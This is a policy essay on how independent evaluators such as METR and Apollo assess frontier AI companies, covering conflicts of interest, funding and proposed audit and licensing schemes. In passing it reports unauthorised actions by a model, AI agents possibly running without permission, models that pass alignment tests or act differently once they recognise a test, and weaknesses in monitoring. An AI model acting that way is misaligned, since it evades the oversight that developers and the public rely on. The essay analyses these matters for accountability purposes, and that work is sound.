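METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, is the best known of the private evaluators. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers, and SecureBio concentrates on biological dangers. Irregular and Accenture evaluate AI as a business. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the American center access to major new models before release.

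*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments still relied on public information at the start of 2026. When a company did show an evaluator more, it usually did so under a private contract and could strongly influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluator published. Some of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that would get more work if companies followed its advice, but few people outside the companies know these contracts better.

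The terms have since become easier to see. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot at four companies. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports on the METR team that Anthropic admitted in October, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms that OpenAI agreed with Apollo in November.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | What the company can keep out of the report |
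|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, spring 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and confidential facts about how staff use and monitor them | Any non-public information about itself |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what an employee sees, for a team of six | Non-public information, but it has no veto over publication |
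| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, for a team of six over four months | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. There is a reason for the rule, since employees can be mistaken, but it could also limit what Apollo can report about problems like the missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack, which an evaluator would learn about by talking to staff.

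Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the November agreements, which also cover METR and two other evaluators, but concludes that they fall short of that promise. Goodfire, one of the two, studies the internal workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which looks a lot like contract work to Mowshowitz. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned it down and stayed independent, but its owners know that OpenAI may try again.

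### What the public can check

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which assesses how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid giving other developers information that could speed them up. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning, so they have to trust METR where they would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic.

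METR's judgment matters a great deal because the field has few agreed methods. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself, warned against "putting the cart before the horse" by talking about auditing and verifying. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and that a model that does well on alignment tests may simply have learned to pass them. Leniency is therefore harder to detect in an AI evaluator, who may only have made a slightly generous guess, than in a financial auditor, who has to depart from written standards that another accountant can look up.

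Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some information from outside evaluators. METR's *Updates* disclose two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but an organisation that holds several competitors' secrets is an attractive target.

The spring pilot had a different weakness. Any company could leave before approving the use of its information, and nobody would announce that it had left. If five companies had joined and one had withdrawn after METR found something alarming there, the public would have read a report on the other four without learning that a fifth had taken part.

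METR also disclosed how its need for good relations with the companies had affected the report. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, which were not flattering. It judged that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started running on a small scale without anyone's knowledge or permission, though they couldn't have made such an operation hard to stop. Still, METR's disclosure is the best available evidence that dependence on access softens what an evaluator writes.

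### METR's money

METR relies on donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. In 2024 a group of philanthropists gave it about $17 million through the Audacious Project, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Donors promised it about $71 million more in the six months to August 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute is among METR's supporters, and METR earns a little from a contract with the European Union's AI Office.

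METR does accept free use of the companies' models for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that the companies sell this access and that METR's share is worth millions of dollars. The objection is fair, but METR has $71 million in new commitments and could fairly easily pay for much of its use of public models. It can't buy access to unreleased models, so it depends more on the companies' permission than on free use.

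Gyges also traces some of METR's money indirectly to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from Anthropic investors. Coefficient funded a programme at RAND, a research institute, and that programme gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits he can't prove it. Even if he is right, the donors would gain from a lenient METR only if its reports noticeably affected Anthropic's value, and nobody has shown that the donors asked for anything. The larger concern is that much of the field relies on this one funder. In *Funders*, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, records a $22.7 million gift from Coefficient in October 2026.

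Commercial evaluators have more direct financial ties. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues disclose in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that three of them work for Irregular, which sells testing and auditing to frontier companies, and that the paper's advice could expand Irregular's market. They gave the disclosure to their peer reviewers and asked them to look for bias, which most papers in the field don't do.

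Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, and in December 2025 it agreed to train about 30,000 staff to use Claude. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is far too large to need Anthropic's business to survive, but it would find it awkward to tell the public that a product it recommends to clients is dangerous.

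### Friends, relatives and former colleagues

Two personal ties drew attention in September 2026. Joe Benton had just left Anthropic's safety team for METR. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies.

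A METR spokesperson answered that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended, so his wife was not investigating the organisation while he helped to govern it. That leaves open when he and the foundation began talking. Christiano also founded the Alignment Research Center, which METR was part of until 2023, so his connection with METR is not only through his wife and goes back to before the two organisations separated.

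METR had already acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues, probably correctly, that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. But the ties don't all favour the companies. Benton left Anthropic to hold AI companies to account, and he knows its weak points better than most outsiders do.

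AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to judge what models can do. If only a few hundred people can do this work, most of them will have worked with, lived with or married one another, so it is reasonable to tolerate some ties for now. But the small pool doesn't justify leaving those ties undisclosed, or letting someone assess a relative's employer when a colleague could do it.

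A shortage of staff and resources also limits how much METR can do. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, and the six people it placed at Anthropic amount to about one evaluator for every 880 employees. A member of METR, quoted in *The situation we are in*, calls the organisation "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development. Even so, in three weeks one METR employee found several new weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

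### Shared beliefs

Some people at METR have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI catastrophe as a priority. Critics close to the White House worry that such people will exaggerate the danger, while Gyges worries that METR will be too kind to Anthropic. Both worries could be justified, since an evaluator might overstate the risk from AI in general and still give too much credit to a company whose leaders share its fears.

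Bias from beliefs is harder to remove than bias from money or marriage, because a person can sell shares or step aside from a case but can't simply stop expecting a catastrophe. An evaluator without strong views about catastrophic risk would have less of this bias, but might not look as hard for dangers. A practical remedy is to use evaluators who disagree with each other, since a second evaluator, like a second company's warning, adds little if it shares the first one's assumptions.

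METR's record suggests that its ties to Anthropic don't stop it from criticising the company. In May it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. METR has also judged another Anthropic report fairly favourably, so it doesn't seem to criticise automatically. However, it is easier to tell a company that its argument is weak than to tell the public that a model worth billions should not be released.

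### Governments also need permission

A government institute doesn't depend on donors, and a company can't buy it. But unless a law gives it access, it can test only what companies let it test. In 2025 Anthropic gave Britain's AI Security Institute models at several stages of development, along with confidential security information, and used the results to improve its safeguards. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites the *Financial Times*.

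Only weeks before, the institute had reported the unauthorised actions of Mythos 5, the previous version. Anthropic may have been punishing the institute, or the reason may have been that only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to American organisations, after a US government review, and had still let the British test it. The public doesn't know the reason, and other evaluators who consider publishing something embarrassing can't rule out that it was punishment.

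Governments have interests of their own as well. The Commerce Department, which houses the American institute, also promotes American business.

### A review without special access

Some outside reviewers have no special access that a company could take away. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims.

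Six reviewers each worked on the safety case for about a day a week over three months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise the reviewers used public material. Each first read the case alone, so that they wouldn't settle too early on a shared opinion. The team then checked the logic step by step, drew up its own list of ways the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence and wrote counterarguments. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, because its developers would naturally have looked for reasons to think it was safe.

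Barrett and colleagues found important gaps in Google DeepMind's safety case. They couldn't tell whether the company had used it in deciding to release the model or had meant it only as research. The safety case didn't define the harm it was ruling out or fully describe the system and its surroundings, and the test results only weakly supported the broad conclusions. Barrett and colleagues didn't conclude that the model was dangerous, and they thought these gaps were typical of the field. They praised the company for publishing the case at all.

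Four months of one person's work was enough to find serious faults in a leading company's argument, and some of the reviewers were working on their first safety case. Their experience came partly from other safety-critical industries, which suggests that there are more competent reviewers than the companies imply. But the review appeared in April 2026, ten months after Google DeepMind published its summary of the model's tests, so it was too late to affect that release. Although reviewers can find bad arguments in a published document, they can't use it to find tests that the company left out.

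Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even testing a finished model would have missed the Hugging Face attack, which happened long before any release. Apollo had an interest in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the dates support what it says.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether an auditor's incentives change what it reports comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The law there required many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

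The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers also went back to some plants, without warning the auditors, and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched those of the engineers.

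Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. If emissions followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would make an average plant cleaner than about 58% of plants.

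The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the central pool rather than the repeat measurements. That matters for AI because repeat measurements are the hardest part to copy. An engineer can measure emissions from the same chimney a week later, but nobody has a way to measure the chance that a model will escape control, and a model may behave differently once it recognises a test. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors. With five AI companies and perhaps a dozen qualified evaluators, random assignment would often pick someone with a connection to the company.

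METR already avoids the problem of being paid by the companies it evaluates, but those companies still choose it. OpenAI picked its four evaluators, much as factories in Gujarat picked their auditors under the old rules, and decided what each would study.

### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. For decades they earned their money from investors who bought their reports. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, but Standard & Poor's didn't do so for corporate bonds until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) used the gap between those dates in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*

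A comparison of Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings while it still charged investors and Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, because both agencies were rating the same bonds.

The increase also occurred only for bonds on which Standard & Poor's had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, which were those likely to bring in large fees or those of lower quality. If it had just decided that its old ratings were too harsh, ratings would probably have risen more evenly. But the study doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, and the bonds date from the 1970s.

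This evidence bears on Accenture and Irregular more than on METR. It also comes from a business in which investors can eventually count how often an agency's top-rated bonds defaulted. An evaluator that wrongly clears AI models could have a perfect record until the first catastrophe, so the damage to its reputation that might restrain a rating agency would come too late. But rating agencies sold thousands of ratings and could earn more by pleasing many issuers, while a nonprofit that evaluates a few models a year has much less to gain.

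### Boeing's employees and the aviation regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration has long let aircraft makers' employees do some of its certification work, because it lacks the staff and often the expertise. At Boeing, these employees checked designs against the agency's rules on its behalf, but Boeing paid and managed them. They did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after new software pushed the nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor.

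A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test of the 737 MAX had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software activated by mistake, and had described the result as catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four Boeing employees who represented the Federal Aviation Administration knew about the test, but none of them told the agency. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the Boeing employees in this role who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

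The Boeing employees were qualified, had excellent access and owed a formal duty to the public. That wasn't enough when their employer wanted the plane certified, and the agency had no good way of knowing what they had left out. The case also weakens the argument from scarcity, since the agency relied on Boeing because Boeing had the experts.

METR's embedded evaluators work inside Anthropic, but Anthropic doesn't pay them or decide on their promotions, and they can publish. They have less power than Boeing's employees did, because they can't refuse to certify a model. An AI company's own safety staff would be a closer parallel to Boeing's employees if a law ever let them certify models on the government's behalf. But the aviation agency could compare the pilot's ten seconds with a figure of four, whereas an AI evaluator who sees a model deceive its testers has no such figure to show a company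 that thinks the result is acceptable.

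## Proposals to separate safety assessment from commercial interest

A company that wants a lenient assessment can choose and pay the assessor, control what it sees and publishes, write the standard, or ignore the result. The main proposals differ in how many of these powers they take away. The White House would leave most of them with the companies. Demis Hassabis wants a standards body like the one that regulates American stockbrokers, and a large group of researchers wants professional audits. Legislators in several states and in Congress prefer to license private assessors called independent verification organisations (IVOs), and some people want the government to test models itself.

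The row for the brokers' model assumes that an AI body would work like the brokers' regulator. The last row assumes a law requiring companies to take part.

| Design | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What it may see | Who sets the standard | Who publishes | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Company | Company | Not specified | Company | Nobody has to; reports go to the board | Company |
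| Brokers' model | The body uses its own staff | Member companies | What its rules demand | The body, with a government agency's approval | The body | The body, subject to the agency's review |
| Graded audits | Company, on standard terms | Usually the company | More at each level | Auditing profession, under an approved overseer | Auditor and company, in summary | Company |
| FRONTIER Act | Company, from a licensed list | Company | Unredacted records at any time | Commerce Department and the IVO | Company, with redactions | Commerce Secretary |
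| IVOs paid from a common fund | Fund administrator | All companies, by law | What the assessor's plan requires | Separate standards body | Assessor, in a short public statement | Regulators or courts |
| Government testing | Government | Taxpayers or fees | What the law demands | Government | Government | Government, if it issues licences |

### Industry self-policing

The voluntary accord that Trump and the companies' leaders signed on 29 September 2026 leaves nearly everything to the companies. Each company promises to set up "robust internal controls", hire an outside auditor to assess whether they work, and have a board committee read the reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump also planned a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact,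 back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

An auditor who checks only whether a company's controls work doesn't have to ask whether they are good enough. A company could promise to test once a year whether its models can help with biological weapons, do so on time, and pass its audit even if it released a new model every two months.

*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump telling reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other". Competitors have a motive to find each other's faults, but a company that expects its rival to test it next also has a reason to test leniently. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models and both published the results, but neither could examine the other's unreleased systems.

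The main objection to such promises is that a company can ignore them when they become expensive. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations argued that technology companies "cannot be allowed to set their own rules" (ARI, 2026). They asked for government safety standards and compulsory, independent audits. The signatories range from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

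Supporters of self-policing answer that AI changes too fast for legislation. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological advances had already made Congress's earlier work on AI principles obsolete. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and its text leaves open the possibility that Congress will later turn its steps into law.

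The White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". It may also bind the companies legally, because American law forbids businesses to deceive their customers. The Federal Trade Commission could sue a company that advertises safety controls it doesn't have. But Duball noticed that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

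### A regulator run by the industry

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private nonprofit that almost every firm selling securities to the American public has to join. Its members' fees pay for it. It writes rules, sends examiners into firms, and can fine or expel members. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, has to approve its rules and can overturn its decisions.

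A body like this could pay closer to industry salaries than a government department can, and could change its rules faster than Congress changes a law. It might also ease the antitrust problem the companies complain about, since American courts have sometimes exempted conduct that a financial regulator supervises.

That exemption has protected price-fixing before. For most of two centuries, members of the New York Stock Exchange charged fixed commissions. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law didn't apply to those commissions, because the Securities and Exchange Commission had the power to supervise them. Customers had been paying cartel prices with a regulator's permission, which makes the case a strong example for David Sacks, who accuses the AI companies of wanting a cartel.

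An industry-funded body would also be easier to capture in AI than in finance. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so few of them matter much to its budget. If five AI companies paid equal fees, each would supply a fifth of the body's money, and the body would also depend on them for most of its experts. Even FINRA missed Bernard Madoff's fraud. It and its predecessor, whose board Madoff had once sat on, had examined his brokerage for years.

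Supporters can answer that a government agency would oversee the AI body, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees FINRA. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably can't expel a firm until the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. An AI body with the same limit could not block a release on its own if the company appealed.

### Audits with levels of assurance

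Brundage and colleagues propose audits of the whole company, including how it uses unreleased models and makes safety decisions. Because "audited" can mean almost anything, they define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At the second, auditors see more confidential material and take less on trust. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

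Brundage and colleagues place the best practice of early 2026 at the first level and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think the third and fourth are not yet feasible. Even excellent auditors therefore can't currently determine whether a company is hiding something serious.

An audit of a model can go out of date within days. Under one proposal, auditors would list the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and the conclusion would lapse automatically when those conditions change. A company that gave a model new tools, for example, could no longer cite the old result.

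Critics of such audits usually object that companies will shop for a lenient auditor. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created in 2002 to inspect accounting firms. Their case for waiting periods is good. The accounting firm KPMG, for example, hired people from that board and through them obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits the board was about to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million fine in 2019.

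Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, but no score that a model has to reach. One of its rules is that nobody should assess a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it. This rule wouldn't by itself cover the METR investigator whose husband joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, because a board seat is not a shareholding.

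### What the law already requires

Most existing laws make companies describe their own safety work and don't require anyone else to check it.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them in August 2026 | The Act doesn't require it; companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise it, with exceptions |
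| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Not required; a company must disclose how far it used outside evaluators |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the US House of Representatives | Annual audit, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers |

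The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most capable models test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice adds that signatories should use qualified independent evaluators, unless the new model is much like one already shown to be safe or they search early and can't find anyone suitable. Because qualified evaluators are so scarce, a company might often be able to use the second exception honestly.

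The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it. It can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. California and New York have no similar power to stop a release. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking a rule. New York's law creates an office to oversee developers, requires them to report a serious incident within 72 hours, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat offences.

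Illinois is the first state to require outside audits for catastrophic risk. Its auditors must be competent and financially independent of the AI companies, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets assessors apply for official recognition, but no developer has to use one. Connecticut is trying out a similar voluntary scheme with up to five assessors.

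### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Under the IVO model, the government would set goals and license private experts to judge whether companies meet them. Fathom, the model's most active promoter, says that outsiders now rely almost entirely on what developers choose to tell them. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Fathom's contributor calls this "flying blind". Fathom's own poll found that 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs, but few of them are likely to have heard of one before the pollster explained it.

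The FRONTIER Act would set up two checks. Each large developer would hire an auditor every year to see whether it followed its own safety framework. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also retain a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework was adequate. The second check matters more because it addresses the weakness of the White House accord. An IVO could see unredacted records at any time, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

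If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. An emergency order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on new findings. The company could challenge the order at a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it, and then in court. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, by contrast, the government would have to persuade a judge before blocking anything.

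The bill also defines a reportable incident more broadly than California's law does, covering any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would presumably count. Most violations would cost up to $1 million a day, which is about 0.5% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

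IVOs would apply a weak standard. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts a risk as acceptably reduced if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Suppose a company expects its model to bring $1 trillion in benefits, and the model has a 5% chance of killing a million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, a little less than US agencies normally use, the expected loss is $500 billion, so the model passes. The company would also be the main source of evidence about the benefits.

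The company would also choose its own IVO. Suppose there are five licensed IVOs, each with an independent 20% chance of clearing a particular dangerous model. An IVO picked at random would clear it 20% of the time. But there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five would clear it, and a company that could predict their decisions would pick an IVO that would. Companies can't predict their assessors that well, but they would get better at it with experience.

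The bill gives an IVO a reason to be strict, because it would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It could keep the licence if it had pointed out the fault and the company had not fixed it. But this penalty would apply only after something had visibly gone wrong. The bill would also require an annual report to Congress on whether IVOs are independent, and would bar a company from hiring a compliance auditor if either had a financial interest in the other.

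Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, defends leaving detailed technical standards out of the bill because they would soon be out of date. It predicts that specialist assessors would have more expertise and capacity than a government department, and that competition between them would help. Competition would help if companies wanted the most thorough assessment, but most would probably prefer a quick and friendly one.

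Many safety campaigners dislike that the bill would displace the central parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The letter published by ARI, by contrast, asked Congress to set a minimum that states could exceed. General laws on negligence and consumer protection and state laws that protect children would still apply.

The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. The last step recorded in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the bill's referral to two House committees. Bipartisan talks on a Senate bill had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026), and the president opposes legislation. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

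### Companies that pay but don't choose

In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed taking the choice of assessor away from AI companies. The law would require the companies to pay into a common fund. An administrator, independent of both the companies and the assessors, would invite licensed IVOs to bid for each job. Each bidder would submit a plan stating what it will test and what it needs to see. The administrator would compare the plans on quality before considering price, and rotate the work among the bidders that qualify. A company could object to an assessor that has a conflict of interest or lacks the right skills, but it couldn't choose the replacement.

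The assessor gets paid the same amount for carrying out its plan, whatever it finds, and it can't sell the company advice on how to fix faults. If the company won't hand over evidence, an arbitrator decides whether it must. The assessor can also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company can't pass by withholding information.

The company and a supervising body would receive the full findings, as would a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. Anyone settling a dispute would see the relevant parts, and a business whose use of the model was assessed would get the findings on that use. Policymakers, standards bodies and the public would get anonymous results combined from many assessments. The public would also get a short statement on each assessment that gives its scope, overall result and limits. This is a compromise with the companies'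 need for secrecy, so the public would still have to trust the assessor's reasoning, though the supervising body could check it.

The evidence from Gujarat's pollution auditors and from credit ratings favours having a third party assign assessors over letting companies choose their own. But legislators have found this hard to adopt. In 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities. The final law only required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never set up the board.

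Some of the precedents that Kalkar and colleagues cite are weaker than they appear. The accounting board collects compulsory fees from companies, but the fees pay for inspecting auditors, and each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. Their other main example, the fees that drug makers pay the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), shows that companies can influence reviews even when they can't choose the reviewer. The 1992 law that introduced those fees came with deadlines for the agency's reviews, and the agency negotiates new targets with the industry every five years. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though the FDA disputed their data. AI companies would also press for deadlines if they had to pay for the assessments.

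Speed is a serious problem for the proposal. Kalkar and colleagues say that leading companies release a new model about every two months. A bidding round, the tests, the company's reply and a dispute could easily take longer. The researchers propose limiting compulsory assessment to risky uses and continuing to monitor systems after release. That makes sense for a program that screens job applicants, but it helps less with a model that might escape during training.

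The proposal also requires several institutions that don't exist yet and more qualified assessors than are now available. Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of the fund on training and phase in the rules. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and a compulsory fund would presumably bring organisations like theirs more work. They also criticise current plans for focusing too much on catastrophe, so assessors under their proposal might spend most of their time on more ordinary harm.

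### One release under two designs

Suppose a company has finished a model and wants to release it on 1 May. Its own tests suggest that the model might help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but the results are ambiguous. A competitor plans a similar release three weeks later.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company uses the IVO it has employed for two years. The IVO wants two more months of laboratory tests. The company replies that its filters block nearly all dangerous questions, and forecasts the medical discoveries the model will make possible. The IVO has to weigh those benefits against a risk it can't measure. Neither side mentions that the IVO's contract is up for renewal in June. The IVO decides the filters are adequate and recommends some improvements. Since it doesn't consider the danger imminent, it has no duty to alert the Commerce Secretary, and the company releases the model on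 time.

Nobody in this scenario lies or breaks the law, but the company's interest still affects the assessment through its choice of independent verification organization (IVO), the IVO's hope of a renewed contract, and the estimate of the benefits.

Under the common fund, the administrator assigns an assessor that has never worked for the company. The company objects that one of the assessor's staff used to work for its competitor. It loses, but the argument takes two weeks. It then says that some of its training data is too secret to share, and the arbitrator accepts a summary instead. The assessor reports that the filters failed one test and that it had too little evidence to judge the rest, and the company can't suppress or soften these findings.

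The company can still release the model. Kalkar and colleagues insist that an assessor's findings are "evidence, not verdicts", and leave it to regulators and courts to act on them. If no regulator has the power to stop the model, the company can publish the statement and start selling the model the same day. Its commercial interest can therefore still affect the dispute over access and, above all, the final decision on release. A law could combine the fund's way of choosing assessors with the Commerce Secretary's power to suspend a model, though the company could then lobby the Secretary.

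### Testing and licensing by government

If a government tests models itself, the company has no influence over who does the testing. If the government also issues licences, the company has to show that a model is safe before selling it, as a drug maker does with a drug. In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for AI legislation that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). She may have more influence over the next bill, since the Democrats won control of Congress a month later. Senate negotiators had earlier drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

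Critics fear that politicians would use licensing powers against companies they dislike, and the government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 gives them good reason. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) points out that no independent body could contest the decisions when a leading model went on sale, was suspended and then returned that year. A licensing agency could also be slow or ignorant, because people who understand these models can earn far more at the companies.

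Supporters of government control answer that the law can limit how it is used. The FRONTIER Act's time limits, written findings and right to a hearing are meant to do this. They would make a purely political order harder to defend, but a company could still lose 45 days of sales before anyone overturned it. Supporters also point to industries where governments already make the final decision. Williams and Scurrell cite aviation, where a manufacturer's own assurance of safety isn't accepted. But the 737 MAX showed that a government that lacks its own experts may end up relying on the company's.

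### Liability and insurance

Courts can make caution profitable without anyone assessing a model in advance. If a company has to pay for all the harm it causes, it will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The company usually knows its own risks best, so it is well placed to make that decision. According to Duball, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks of AI requires "robust legal liability", among other things. OpenAI already faces a class action over the attack on Hugging Face.

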